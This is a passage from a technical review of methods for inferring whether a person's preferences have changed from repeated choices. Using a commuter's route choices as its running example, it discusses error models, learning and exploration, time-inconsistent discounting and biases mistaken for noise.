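More importantly, a significant result doesn't show why independence failed. Birnbaum acknowledges that the variance test can't distinguish links between answers from a shift in all the probabilities during the experiment, which practice or tiredness could cause.

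The variance test can also miss real changes. If only one preference changes, no other answer moves with it, so the variance needn't rise. The running record has only one question, so shuffling it never alters the variance. If the date of the possible change were known in advance, the assistant could compare the two halves instead. When the 23 choices of A and 17 of B are randomly reordered, the halves differ by at least seven choices of A about 5% of the time, so the evidence for a change is borderline.

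Birnbaum has the better case on independence. But to claim that true preferences changed, he must also assume that whatever stays the same within a block and differs between blocks is a preference.

### Whether the method recovers the truth

Birnbaum and Wan tested the method on simulated people whose true preferences they knew. In one set of simulations, a person had four possible sets of preferences. After every block, the person could move only to a neighbouring set, with a probability of 0.1 in each direction. The error rate was 0.10 for every question. With 10,000 blocks of data, the method estimated the error rate correctly to two decimal places, and its estimates of how often the person held each set of preferences were within 0.02 of the truth. It did equally well on five other simulated data sets in which preferences changed.

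The basic equations don't use the order of the blocks, so they couldn't distinguish preferences that persisted from preferences that the simulation redrew for each block. Birnbaum and Wan needed a hidden-state model to make that distinction. The model also estimates the chance of moving from one set of preferences to another.

In a seventh data set, every answer was independent of the others. The method fitted it with one fixed set of preferences and error rates of about 0.35. As with the two routes earlier, a person who draws new preferences for every answer could produce the same data, so the method counts any fluctuation faster than a block as error. This suits an assistant meant to find lasting changes, but a high error rate therefore doesn't prove that the person was careless.

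These results confirm that the equations work when their assumptions are true, since the same assumptions generated the data. They depend on far more data than any real person would provide, so Birnbaum and Wan also ran the shuffling tests on shorter records. The table combines the results for five data sets with gradually changing preferences, giving 100 simulated people for each record length.

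| Blocks per person | Significant variance | Significant positive correlation | Significant negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 32 | 2 |
| 20 | 66 | 30 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 38 | 5 |

All of these simulated people had changing preferences, yet with 20 blocks the correlation test missed about two-thirds of them. An assistant shouldn't take a non-significant result as evidence that preferences are stable. The simulated people within each data set were identical, yet some passed the test and others failed, which supports Birnbaum's reply to Cha and colleagues about inconsistent results.

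Longer records helped the variance test much more than the correlation test. This is probably because the simulated preferences changed every few blocks, so reversals stopped becoming more common once blocks were about ten apart. In a record of 100 blocks, most pairs are further apart than that. An assistant might do better to compare only blocks that are fairly close together.

Birnbaum and Wan suggest that a proper test of the drifting-parameter model would have people visit a laboratory for an hour a week over 20 weeks and complete ten blocks of questions each time. Few people would answer that many questions for a software assistant, so the assistant might instead collect repeated answers during normal use, for example by asking someone to confirm their route a few minutes after they choose it.

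### When the method gives the wrong answer

People who are asked again so soon may remember what they said. If they repeat an answer from memory, their errors won't show, so the method will underestimate e and count some of the remaining error as change.

Suppose a person's preference never changes and e is 0.10, but half the time they simply repeat their first answer. Reversals within blocks fall from 18% to 9%. If they have forgotten their answers by the next block, reversals between blocks stay at 18%. The assistant will estimate e at about 0.05 and wrongly conclude that the true preference differed in 11% of pairs of blocks.

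If forgetting between one block and the next were the whole explanation, reversals between blocks would be equally common at every distance, as they are for a fixed preference. If reversals keep rising as the blocks get further apart, something else must contribute, although it could be memories that fade over several blocks.

Putting more time or more questions between the two answers makes memory less of a problem, but it also gives preferences more time to change. Birnbaum accepts that preferences might change in the middle of a block, in which case the method counts the change as error. If the error rate e is 0.10 and the preference has a one-in-ten chance of switching between the two answers, 24% of answers will reverse within blocks, and the assistant will estimate e at 0.14. If the true preference differs between blocks in 20% of comparisons, the assistant will estimate that share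 at only 12.5%.

Birnbaum and Wan simulated this problem by letting preferences change between the two answers as often as they changed between blocks. With 10,000 blocks, the model fit poorly enough to reveal the problem in all six data sets. Their measure of misfit averages about 53 when the model is right and is significant above 71, and the six values ranged from 277 to 8,681. But the excess over 53 is proportional to the number of blocks, so with 50 blocks it would be between about 1 and 43. It must exceed 18 to be significant, so an assistant with 50 blocks would often miss the problem.

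Changes in the error rate are less serious. Suppose the preference is fixed, but e rises from 0.10 in the first half to 0.30 in the second because the person is tired. Reversals within blocks average 30%, and reversals between the halves are 34%. An assistant that assumed a constant error rate would conclude that the preference differed between the halves in 10% of comparisons. It could find the mistake by calculating reversals within blocks separately for each half, which would give 18% and 42%.

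The method is most vulnerable to biases that stay the same within a block. If the app lists the routes in the same order both times, a person who tends to tap the first item will often give the same answer twice, and the method will count the habit as part of their true preference. If the app then reorders the list between blocks, the method will report a change in preference.

Birnbaum varies the positions of the options within a block, which helps expose this kind of bias. Suppose a person likes both routes equally, but being first on the list adds 0.75 to a route's log-odds. If the assistant lists A first for the first question and B first for the second, the person will answer A then B in 46% of blocks and B then A in only 10%. The true-and-error model predicts that the two patterns are equally common, so the assistant would know that something other than random error was affecting the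 answers.

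## Ruling out learning and exploration

Repeated questions can show that a person's answers changed for a lasting reason, but not what the reason was. The person may have learned something about the routes while still wanting the same things.

### How a learner could produce the record

Suppose a person gives quiet a weight of 2 and each minute saved a weight of 0.1, and these weights never change. Route A is quiet and familiar, so it is worth 2. Route B saves 35 minutes, so it is worth 3.5. But the person has hardly used B and thinks it saves only 2 minutes, so it seems worth 0.2. They choose by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, using their current estimate. After each trip on B, they average its result with the earlier ones and with their first guess, which counts as much as five trips.

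| Trips on B so far | Estimated minutes saved | P(A) | Average number of evenings up to and including the next trip on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.86 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 11.4 | 0.70 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 0.64 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 0.58 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 18.5 | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 24.0 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 17 | 27.5 | 0.32 | 1.5 |

This person takes 20 evenings on average to make their first 5 trips on B and another 20.5 to make the next 12. That closely matches the running record, which has 5 choices of B in the first half and 12 in the second.

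The learner also explains the order of the choices about as well as drift does. For the example order used earlier, the learner's log-likelihood is −26.56, compared with −26.41 for a single reversal of preference on an unknown date. The learner has three adjustable numbers and the reversal has two, so after the Akaike penalty the reversal would be ahead by about 1 on the log-likelihood scale, which is only weak evidence for it.

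This person learns about B only when choice noise leads them to choose it. Someone who deliberately tried B to learn about it would learn faster.

### Assisting someone who is still learning

Chan and colleagues study how an assistant can help such a person. Their model extends the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which someone chooses repeatedly between options without knowing their average rewards. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

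1. The person suggests an option, based on which options came up in earlier rounds and what rewards they brought.
2. The assistant sees the suggestion and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees what the assistant picked and receives the reward, which the assistant never sees.

The average rewards are fixed, so if the suggestions change, the cause is learning or noise.

Suppose first that the person is a noisy expert, who already knows which option is best and only slips at random. The assistant can then simply pick whatever the person has suggested most often. The chance that a worse option leads the count falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the total loss stays finite however long the two continue. If the person suggests the better of two options with probability f, the expected total loss is at most

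(value gap) / (√f − √(1 − f))²

When f is 0.75, this comes to about 7.5 evenings on the wrong route. When f is 0.55, it comes to about 200.

The same rule can fail permanently if the person is a greedy learner, who always suggests the option with the best average so far. Suppose A is always worth 0.5, while B is worth 1 when the road is clear and 0 when it is jammed. The road is clear four evenings in five, so B is worth 0.8 on average. The person tries B once, hits a jam and suggests A the next evening. Each route now has one suggestion, and if the assistant breaks the tie in favour of the latest, it picks A. The person learns nothing new about B, so they go on suggesting A, and A's lead in the count grows. The first try of B hits a jam one time in five, and the two of them then lose an average of 0.3 an evening indefinitely. An observer who saw only the suggestions would conclude that the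 person had tried B and preferred A.

Chan and colleagues prove that the assistant can avoid this trap by sometimes overriding the suggestion. It keeps trying every option indefinitely, though less and less often, and otherwise picks the most frequent suggestion. The person's averages then approach the true values. If the person suggests the option with the best average more often than any other, the average loss per round shrinks to zero. However, the assistant sometimes sends the person down a route they didn't ask for.

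Their experiments used simulated people choosing between four options, each of which paid either 1 or 0 with its own unknown probability. Five of the simulated people were learners:

- The epsilon-greedy learner picked the option with the best average 90% of the time and a random option otherwise.
- The win-stay-lose-shift learner repeated an option that had just paid off and switched at random after one that hadn't.
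- The Thompson-sampling learner picked each option with the probability that it was the best, given the results so far.
- The upper-credible-limit learner favoured options that might plausibly turn out to be good, with some choice noise. Psychologists have used this strategy as a model of human behaviour.
- The Gittins-index learner followed the best possible strategy for someone who goes on choosing indefinitely and discounts later rewards.

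The first experiment tested how much an observer could infer about the four payoff probabilities from five choices. The score is the log-density of the true probabilities under the observer's final beliefs. The observer's starting beliefs score zero, so a negative score means the choices left the observer worse informed.

| Person | Observer uses the right model | Observer assumes a noisy expert |
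|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Noisy expert | 1.55 | 1.55 |

For three of the five learners, treating the learner as a noisy expert was worse than ignoring its choices. Using the correct model of the learner always helped, but it helped very little for Thompson sampling and upper credible limit.

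In the main experiment, Chan and colleagues trained an assistant for each kind of person and then paired each assistant with all the other kinds for 50 rounds. Someone who always picked the best option would earn 40 on average. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance.

| Person | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes a noisy expert | Assistant assumes the wrong kind of learner |
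|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 | −2.20 to −0.11 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | −2.21 to +0.94 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 | −1.53 to +0.66 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 | −1.19 to +2.51 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 to −0.28 |
| Noisy expert | +1.46 | +1.46 | −3.09 to +1.28 |

The largest loss in the table, 3.95, comes from mistaking an epsilon-greedy learner for a noisy expert. The assistant probably treats the first few suggestions as informed choices and settles on an option before the person has tried the others. Mistaking an expert for a learner can also cause a large loss. The noisy expert lost 3.09 with an assistant trained for the Gittins index. The safest assumption was that the person was an epsilon-greedy learner, which helped everyone except the Gittins-index learner, who was close to optimal without help.

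People who do well alone are not always the easiest to help. Win-stay-lose-shift is a poor strategy on its own because it abandons good options after a single bad result. But with the right assistant, its average loss relative to the best option fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. The assistant can infer from each of the person's suggestions whether the previous option paid off. Across a dozen strategies, the more a person's first five suggestions revealed about the best option, the smaller the loss with assistance (a correlation of −0.82).

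In another version, the assistant moved first and could either pick an option itself or let the person pick. An assistant trained for a learner first tried all the options so that the person could estimate each one fairly, then watched what the person chose, and finally kept to the option that seemed best. An assistant trained for a noisy expert started by watching the person choose.

These results all come from simulations, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which strategy real people follow. The results are better evidence that the choice of model matters than of how much an assistant would gain or lose with a real person.

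### What a learner can reveal

Learning can also make preferences easier to infer, provided the observer sees what happened after each choice. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give the example of a person with two buttons. One produces an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. If ε is 0.5, the buttons make no difference, so someone who knows this presses them at random and reveals nothing about which fruit they prefer. A learner who doesn't know it may press the first button, get an apple and press it again. This suggests that they like apples, whereas switching to the other button would suggest that they don't.

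The same effect can help distinguish between rewards that produce identical expert behaviour, as potential shaping does. Giles and Chan built an environment with four such rewards. Watching the expert 500 times gave no information about which reward was the true one, but watching a learner with a β of 5 identified it almost with certainty, because the learner would react differently to the same early experiences under each reward.

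Learners were more informative than experts only in some cases. In a simulated grid with 25 possible rewards, a learner revealed more than an expert when both had a β of 2, but the expert revealed more when β was 10. In randomly generated environments, each demonstration by a learner was less informative than one by an expert, but 200 of them together were more informative. An expert's demonstrations repeatedly show the best way to behave, while a learner's changes in behaviour show how they felt about many different outcomes.

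The observer can benefit from this only if it knows that the person is learning. With 25 equally likely rewards, the observer starts by giving the true one a 4% probability. Giles and Chan let the observer watch 181 demonstrations with the wrong model, taking either a learner for an expert or an expert for a learner. In both cases, the probability of the true reward ended up barely above 4%.

Getting the details of the learning wrong did much less harm. Giles and Chan varied a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the person relies on rewards they have received rather than their existing estimates. When the true value was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8.

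An observer who mistakes a learner for an expert mostly misinterprets the early demonstrations, before the learner's behaviour settles. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before recording them. An assistant could give less weight to someone's first few trips on a new route. But if it always discards early behaviour, it loses the reactions that make a learner informative.

### Testing for exploration

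Deliberate exploration leaves traces that drift need not. It is worthwhile only if the person can learn something and still has time to use it, which suggests four tests for the running example:

- An explorer should favour whichever route they know least about. Someone who now cares more about time should favour whichever is fastest, familiar or not.
- If a new route C opens, an explorer should try it even if it looks slow and noisy.
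- An explorer should stop trying unfamiliar routes in their last week before moving house, when there is little time left to benefit.
- If the app starts showing B's travel time every evening, whichever route the person takes, they no longer need to take B to find out how long it takes.

Psychologists have studied the effect of the time remaining most directly. In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (2014), Wilson, Geana and colleagues had students play 320 short games with two slot machines. Each machine paid 1 to 100 points, with a fixed average and a standard deviation of 8, and the two averages differed by 4 to 30 points. The experimenters dictated the first four choices of every game. In half of the games the student saw two results from each machine, and in the other half one result from one machine and three from the other. The student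 then had either one free choice or six, and knew in advance which.

In ordinary records of choices, people usually return to options they like, so the option they know least about is often one that has already disappointed them. The dictated choices prevent this because the experimenters set how much the student knew about each machine, regardless of how well it had paid. That control ends once the student starts choosing freely, so Wilson and colleagues analysed only the first free choice.

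In the games with unequal information, their model is a version of the Boltzmann formula:

log-odds of the less familiar machine = β (its average so far − the other's average so far + information bonus)

They also allowed for a habit of choosing the left or right machine. The information bonus measures directed exploration, in which the person deliberately chooses the option they will learn more from. A fall in β from games with one free choice to games with six measures random exploration, in which the person's choices vary more and they learn about the options by chance.

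The students did both. With six choices ahead, they picked the less familiar machine half the time even when its average so far was 8 points lower. In the longer games, the information bonus was higher for 25 of the 30 students, and choices were noisier for 28.

The games with one free choice are a baseline. Some people like or dislike unfamiliar options for their own sake, and everyone's choices vary somewhat. As *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains, these tendencies appear even when the person can't use what they learn, so comparing the two kinds of game removes their effect. An assistant needs the same comparison. If someone takes B often whether they have one evening left or thirty, a taste for variety explains this better than exploration does.

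Random exploration makes it harder to tell exploration from choice noise. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* describes it as noise added to the value of each option, which is also how the Boltzmann-rational model represents mistakes. The paper notes that such exploration can be nearly optimal. A low β may therefore be a sensible response to not knowing the options, and an assistant that tried to correct the apparent mistakes would stop the person from learning. β rose again over the longer games, as it should if people vary their choices less once there is less to learn.

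Later experiments suggest that directed and random exploration are separate processes. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, magnetic stimulation of a region at the front of the brain affected directed but not random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found that the rate at which people discount later rewards was correlated only with directed exploration. An assistant that looked only for a preference for unfamiliar options would therefore miss people who explore by choosing more randomly.

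People also differ in how much they explore. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* found less random exploration in older adults. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* found no link between personality questionnaires and exploration, so questionnaires are unlikely to identify who explores most. The slot-machine task measures exploration directly, but even the 144-game version for older adults took 30 to 45 minutes, and people who explore more in the task may not explore more when commuting.

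Deliberate exploration explains the running record poorly. People should explore early, when they have the most time left to use what they learn, but this person chose B mainly in the second half. Exploration would fit only if something made B newly worth trying around evening 20, such as a change to the bus timetable.

The slow learner described earlier fits the record without any such event, but none of these tests would reliably detect someone who learns without trying to. To detect that kind of learning, the assistant should count trips instead of days. After three weeks of working from home, a learner would be about as likely to take A as before, apart from any forgetting, while a drifting preference may have changed. Similarly, closing B for a month should stop a learner's progress towards B but not a drift in preference.

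### When the assistant can't see the outcomes

The running record lists choices but not how the journeys went, so a fixed reward parameter can explain any sequence of choice probabilities if we invent a suitable result for each evening. Suppose β is 1 and the person revises a route's estimated value halfway towards each new result. A single trip on A that turns out about 3 worse than they expected is then enough to lower the log-odds of A from 1.10 to −0.41 overnight.

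Assumptions about the outcomes can rule out some of these histories. If the routes don't change and the person averages everything they have seen, each new trip matters less than the one before. In the first example, the first trip on B raised the estimate by 5.5 minutes and the seventeenth raised it by about 0.4. This kind of learning can't explain a large change after hundreds of trips. Learning can still explain one if the routes change or the person gives more weight to recent trips, because then their estimates may never settle.

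Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, try to recover both a fixed reward and a person's changing beliefs about it without seeing any outcomes. They assume that the person updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Their algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Guess the true reward and the person's initial beliefs.
2. Simulate rewards that the person could have received after each of their choices.
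3. Work out what the person would have believed after each reward, and favour simulated histories in which those beliefs make the observed choices likely.
4. Adjust the guesses to fit these histories better, and repeat.

In simulations with three agents that learned from results, the average error in the estimated beliefs was 0.12 to 0.14, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for a standard method that assumes a fixed reward. The estimates of the true reward improved by a similar amount, but this depended on the assumption that the agent was learning. For an agent that learned the true weights and then partly forgot them, the error was 0.246, compared with 0.251 for the standard method.

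Hüyük and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't assume any particular way of learning. It lets beliefs move as preferences do in the small-step model of drift, adds some preference noise, and doesn't estimate the true reward. The calculation would be the same if we called the moving quantity a preference, so a good fit isn't evidence that the person was learning.

They applied this version to a sample of 2,500 donated livers from American transplant records. For each liver, they compared the patient who received it with two others on the waiting list. They inferred that blood clotting and kidney function mattered little to doctors in 2000 and became much more important in the following years. This fits the introduction in 2002 of a scoring system based largely on these two measures. Their importance later fell as more patients received exemptions from the scores, and rose again after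 a cap on exemptions in 2015.

The method wasn't given information about these events, so it is impressive that the timing matches. But doctors may follow a new scoring system without having learned anything about which patients benefit, and without wanting anything different. Hüyük and colleagues don't claim to identify anyone's real intentions, and they warn against running the method first and looking for events to explain the trends afterwards. Their own explanation of why a third component of the score became more important only in 2008 seems to do this.

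A follow-up, *IBCB* (2024), handles experts who update their behaviour in batches, again without access to the rewards. It scored 0.84 on one measure of how well the fitted model matched new behaviour, compared with 0.82 for the standard fixed-reward method. The small difference suggests that predicting choices is a poor way to tell whether someone is learning.

### Discovering a preference or changing it

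Now suppose the person always knew B saved 35 minutes but couldn't stand the crowds. Each trip makes the crowds a little easier to bear, so B's real value to them rises from 0.2 to 2.75 over 17 trips. The learner's estimates in the first example were the same as these values, so both people have the same probability of taking A after any given number of trips. Both are therefore equally likely to produce any given record of choices, even though only the second person's preferences have drifted.

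Counting trips can't separate these explanations because both depend on experience. Telling the person about the route can separate them if the person lacks a fact. A learner who hears on the first evening that B saves 35 minutes, and believes it, takes A with probability 0.18 from then on. The same information doesn't change the choices of someone who already knew it and dislikes crowds.

Facts don't help if the person is finding out about their own tastes. A viewer can't know for certain from a description whether they will enjoy a thriller. The assistant could instead ask how each trip went as soon as it ends. A person who discovers that they like B should enjoy the first trip about as much as the seventeenth, and more than they expected to. A person who acquires the taste should enjoy the trips more as they go on. The ratings would need careful interpretation, since a pleasant surprise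 may raise the first one and people may stop rating a good route highly once they get used to it.

This test assumes that the person had a definite preference about B before trying it. Chan and colleagues build that assumption into their model, where the average rewards exist from the start and the person only has to find them. The assumption is plausible for travel times and for tastes closely related to ones the person already has, but less plausible for something quite unfamiliar, such as a new kind of music, where the liking may form during the first encounter. In that case there may be no fact about whether the person discovered the preference or acquired it.

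Where the distinction does apply, it affects how an assistant should treat the early choices. If the person discovered that they preferred B, their early choices of A were mistakes, and encouraging them to try B sooner would have helped. If they acquired a taste for B, those choices were right for them at the time, and the same encouragement would have changed what they wanted.

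## Ruling out fixed biases that look like change

Someone with nothing left to learn about the two routes may still choose differently when a new situation triggers a constant bias. Even a small change, such as when the app asks for a decision, can trigger it.

### A preference that reverses as the reward gets close

People tend to want things more when they can have them at once. A common way to model this is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person values a reward at

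value = amount / (1 + delay)

Suppose the delay is measured in days, and on day 0 the person chooses between 10 on day 5 and 15 on day 6. The 15 is worth 15/7, or 2.14, and the 10 is worth 10/6, or 1.67, so they choose the 15. If they can choose again on day 5, the 10 is available immediately and worth 10, while the 15 is a day away and worth 7.5, so they take the 10.

Nothing about the person has changed between the two days. But most methods for inferring preferences assume exponential discounting, with the same γ for every day of delay. The choice on day 0 requires a γ above 2/3 and the choice on day 5 requires one below it, so an assistant with this model must explain the reversal as noise or as a change in the person. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) point out that exponential discounting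 is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

The same bias can reproduce the running record. Suppose B's benefit is getting home early, which is worth 8.24 that same evening. A's benefit is a better night's sleep, which is worth 15.66 the next day. With β at 1, the person's choice depends on when the app asks them to commit to a route:

| When the app asks | Value of A | Value of B | P(A) |
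|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | 15.66 / 3 = 5.22 | 8.24 / 2 = 4.12 | 0.75 |
| On the evening itself | 15.66 / 2 = 7.83 | 8.24 / 1 = 8.24 | 0.40 |

If the app asked a day ahead for the first 20 evenings and on the evening itself for the last 20, this person would take A about 15 times in the first set and about 8 times in the second.

Behaviour over several steps also depends on whether the person foresees their own reversals. In an example from Skalse and Abate, joining a gym is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefit a step after that is worth 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home. A resolute person follows the original plan anyway. A naive person joins and never exercises, while a sophisticated person predicts this and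 doesn't join.

All three have the same reward and discount it in the same way. Someone who joined last year but not this year may therefore have become sophisticated after learning that they don't go. An assistant could easily mistake this for a loss of interest in fitness.

### Inferring biases and preferences together

An assistant can include a person's biases in its model and infer them from the same choices it uses to infer their preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, define a person by what they value, what they believe, how steeply they discount, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how noisy their choices are. Their program calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under each combination of these, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which combinations are likely.

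Their examples involve a person walking through a small town to find a meal. In one, the person follows the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch was closer to where they started, so the route makes little sense for someone who wanted doughnuts all along. If the person knew about both branches, the program infers that they are either very noisy or naive. If they are naive, the cafe must be worth more to them than the doughnuts, but not so much more that they could resist when they reached the shop.

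Evans and colleagues then give the program data on three meals. The person eats doughnuts twice and goes to the cafe once, taking a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the cafe visit as noise. A drift model could instead explain the three meals as a change of mind and a change back. The joint model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe throughout, and this rises if the prior makes very noisy choices less likely.

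Fifty people saw the same three meals, and 54% of them judged that the person preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of error of 7 points, although the usual formula for 50 answers gives about 14. Both ranges include 50%, so the experiment is weak evidence that most people share the program's conclusion. But it suggests that many people don't simply assume that someone prefers what they choose most often.

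Background knowledge strongly affected how people explained a single walk. In one experiment, 120 people had seen earlier trips that suggested the walker preferred the cafe, and they knew the walker had accurate information. They rated temptation, or the effort to avoid it, as the best explanation. In another, 71 people without this background more often suggested that the walker hadn't known about the nearer branch, had wrongly thought another restaurant was open, or simply liked one branch better. The program also ranked these explanations above time inconsistency, which fits the walks only for a narrow range of preferences.

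Agreement between the program and human judges shows that the program explains behaviour in a familiar way, but not that its explanations are correct, because nobody knew what the fictional walkers wanted. Evans and colleagues themselves call for an alternative to human judgement as the standard.

### What stays hidden when people discount inconsistently

Even an assistant that knows exactly how a person discounts may not be able to work out what would be best for them. Suppose option B is worth 0, and option A brings one reward tonight and another tomorrow. The table shows two reward functions that lead a hyperbolic discounter to make the same choices tonight.

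| Reward from A tonight and tomorrow | Value of A if asked tonight | Value of A if asked a day ahead | Value of A with exponential discounting, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 and 10 | 1 | 1.33 | 5 |
| 6 and −10 | 1 | −0.33 | −3 |

With β at 1, both people take A tonight with probability 0.73. But to recommend what each would choose with more patience and consistency, the assistant should recommend A to the first and B to the second. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any environment where actions affect what happens next. For any reward, some other reward produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. Their general result covers every γ except the person's own discount over the first step, which is 0.5 here, and in some environments the problem can also arise at that γ.

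An assistant that guessed the wrong one of these rewards might later conclude that the person's preferences had drifted when they hadn't. If the app began asking a day ahead, the first person would take A with probability 0.79 and the second with probability 0.42, so the assistant would expect one rate and observe the other.

However, asking at both times would tell the two people apart, provided their preferences stayed fixed. With exponential discounting, the extra question would be useless because a day's delay would multiply everything by the same factor. But an error of only 0.1 in the day-ahead log-odds would throw off the estimate of tomorrow's reward by 1.2.

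### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that many biases can reveal a preference that consistent behaviour would hide. In one of their examples, a driver in traffic who plans well ahead makes the same manoeuvre whether they like high or low speeds, so an observer can't tell which they prefer. Among drivers who plan only a short way ahead, one who likes high speeds starts to overtake on the wrong side, while one who prefers low speeds stays in lane.

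To compare biases, they started from the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of what follows. They changed one part of the equation at a time to produce eight departures from perfect rationality. For example, a lower discount factor makes the simulated person short-sighted, and inflating the probability of good outcomes makes them optimistic. They ran each version in 20 random environments with 64 possible rewards, and measured how much probability an observer with the correct model gave to the true reward.

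The observer learned more from seven of the eight departures from rationality, at some strength, than from perfectly rational behaviour. The exception was a distorted response to gains and losses. With records of 30 actions, the longest used, a strong form of optimism was the most informative. Ordinary Boltzmann noise also helped, because without occasional slips the observer can tell which option is better but not by how much.

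This comparison uses the most favourable strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse. It shows that a bias can improve inference, but not that real people's biases usually do. The observer also knew the exact form of the bias, which an assistant rarely will.

An assistant that mistakes a bias for noise can end up with less accurate beliefs than one that ignores the person's choices. Suppose the person prefers A by 1, but B's place at the top of the list adds 1.5 to the log-odds of choosing B. The assistant initially thinks it equally likely that A is better by 1 and that B is, and it uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. After the last 20 choices in the running record, 8 of A and 12 of B, the probability it assigns to A being better falls from 50% to 2%, whereas an assistant that ignored the choices would have stayed at 50%.

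Chan and colleagues report the same pattern in their simulations, where treating a biased person as merely noisy could give worse results than keeping the initial beliefs. They also found evidence that assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength can work better than assuming noise. An assistant that suspects people favour the top of the list should therefore include that bias in its model, even if it can only guess the strength.

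### Errors that last

Sometimes the assistant can't name the bias but can see that the errors repeat. The Boltzmann-rational model draws a fresh error for every choice, so with a known reward, a wrong turn yesterday doesn't make the same wrong turn more likely today. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, instead assume that the person draws a whole policy and keeps to it. Better policies are more likely:

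P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the total reward the person can expect from policy π. In their example, a walker takes a longer route to work four days in a row. The Boltzmann-rational model still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day, while the policy model predicts the longer one.

A simplified version has only two policies: taking A nine times in ten and taking B nine times in ten. Suppose B is better by 1, β is 1 and we count the reward from one evening. The person then has a 0.31 probability of adopting the policy that favours A. After four evenings of A, the assistant is almost sure that they have adopted this policy and gives A a probability of 0.90 for the fifth. The Boltzmann-rational model would still give A a probability of 0.27.

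Lasting habits also make repeated choices weaker evidence about preferences. Suppose one of two options, A or B, is better by 1, but the assistant doesn't know which. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, four choices of A favour A by 55 to 1. With lasting habits, they favour A by only 2.2 to 1, because they are mostly evidence of a single habit. A long run of A followed by a long run of B is therefore much weaker evidence of drift than the same number of independent choices would be.

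Lasting errors can also look like preference change when questions are repeated. If the person forms a new habit for each block, 18% of answers reverse within blocks and 45% reverse between them. The true-and-error equations would then give an estimate that the person's preference differed in 43% of pairs of blocks, even though they preferred B throughout.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The model predicted the players' actions far better than Boltzmann rationality and about as well as a model trained on much more human data. It adapted to a person in less than three minutes of play. This is good evidence that errors persist, at least within a game. But everyone knows the goal of the game, so Laidlaw and Dragan didn't have to infer a reward. They hope their model would improve that inference too.

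### Systematic behaviour recorded as noise

Economists who fit models to choices usually estimate a noise parameter for whatever the preferences don't explain. *What Does Structural Noise Measure?* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi, 2026) shows that this parameter, which works roughly like 1/β, also picks up orderly behaviour that the model can't represent.

The analysis used four studies in which people repeatedly divided a budget between two assets, each paying out in one of two equally likely outcomes. It fitted a common model of attitudes to risk and disappointment to each person's choices. It also measured how far those choices contradicted one another, which doesn't depend on any particular formula for preferences. Any lack of fit that the contradictions don't explain shows how badly the chosen formula describes that person.

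Both contradictions and lack of fit predicted the estimated noise. Even among 208 people with no detected contradictions, those with a worse fit tended to have higher noise estimates. The researchers used three of the studies to predict the noise estimates of 535 people in the fourth, a representative Dutch sample. Contradictions and lack of fit together explained 82% of the variation in these estimates, compared with 33% for contradictions alone.

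A simulation shows why. Some of the simulated people had preferences that the model could represent, while others followed a rule of securing an equal payout in both outcomes, up to 10, and spending the rest on the cheaper asset. In the table, a consistency score of 1 means the choices never contradict one another.

| Simulated person | Consistency score | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the model | 0.97 | 0.034 |
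| Fits the model, with more random variation | 0.88 | 0.121 |
| Follows the rule | 0.97 | 0.217 |
| Follows the rule, with more random variation | 0.88 | 0.279 |

The consistent rule-followers appeared noisier than the much less consistent people who fitted the model. The rule also affected the estimated preferences. At a consistency score of 0.97, the average estimate of one risk-attitude parameter was 0.29 for people who fitted the model and 0.55 for people who followed the rule. If someone adopted the rule halfway through a record, an assistant that fitted each half separately could wrongly report both noisier choices and a drift in preferences.

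The evidence comes from one kind of task, and the main analysis included only 906 of the 1,650 people because the model often produced no usable estimate. Even so, the evidence gives an assistant a reason to look for patterns in apparent noise before concluding that a person has become careless.

### Choosing an option and putting a value on it

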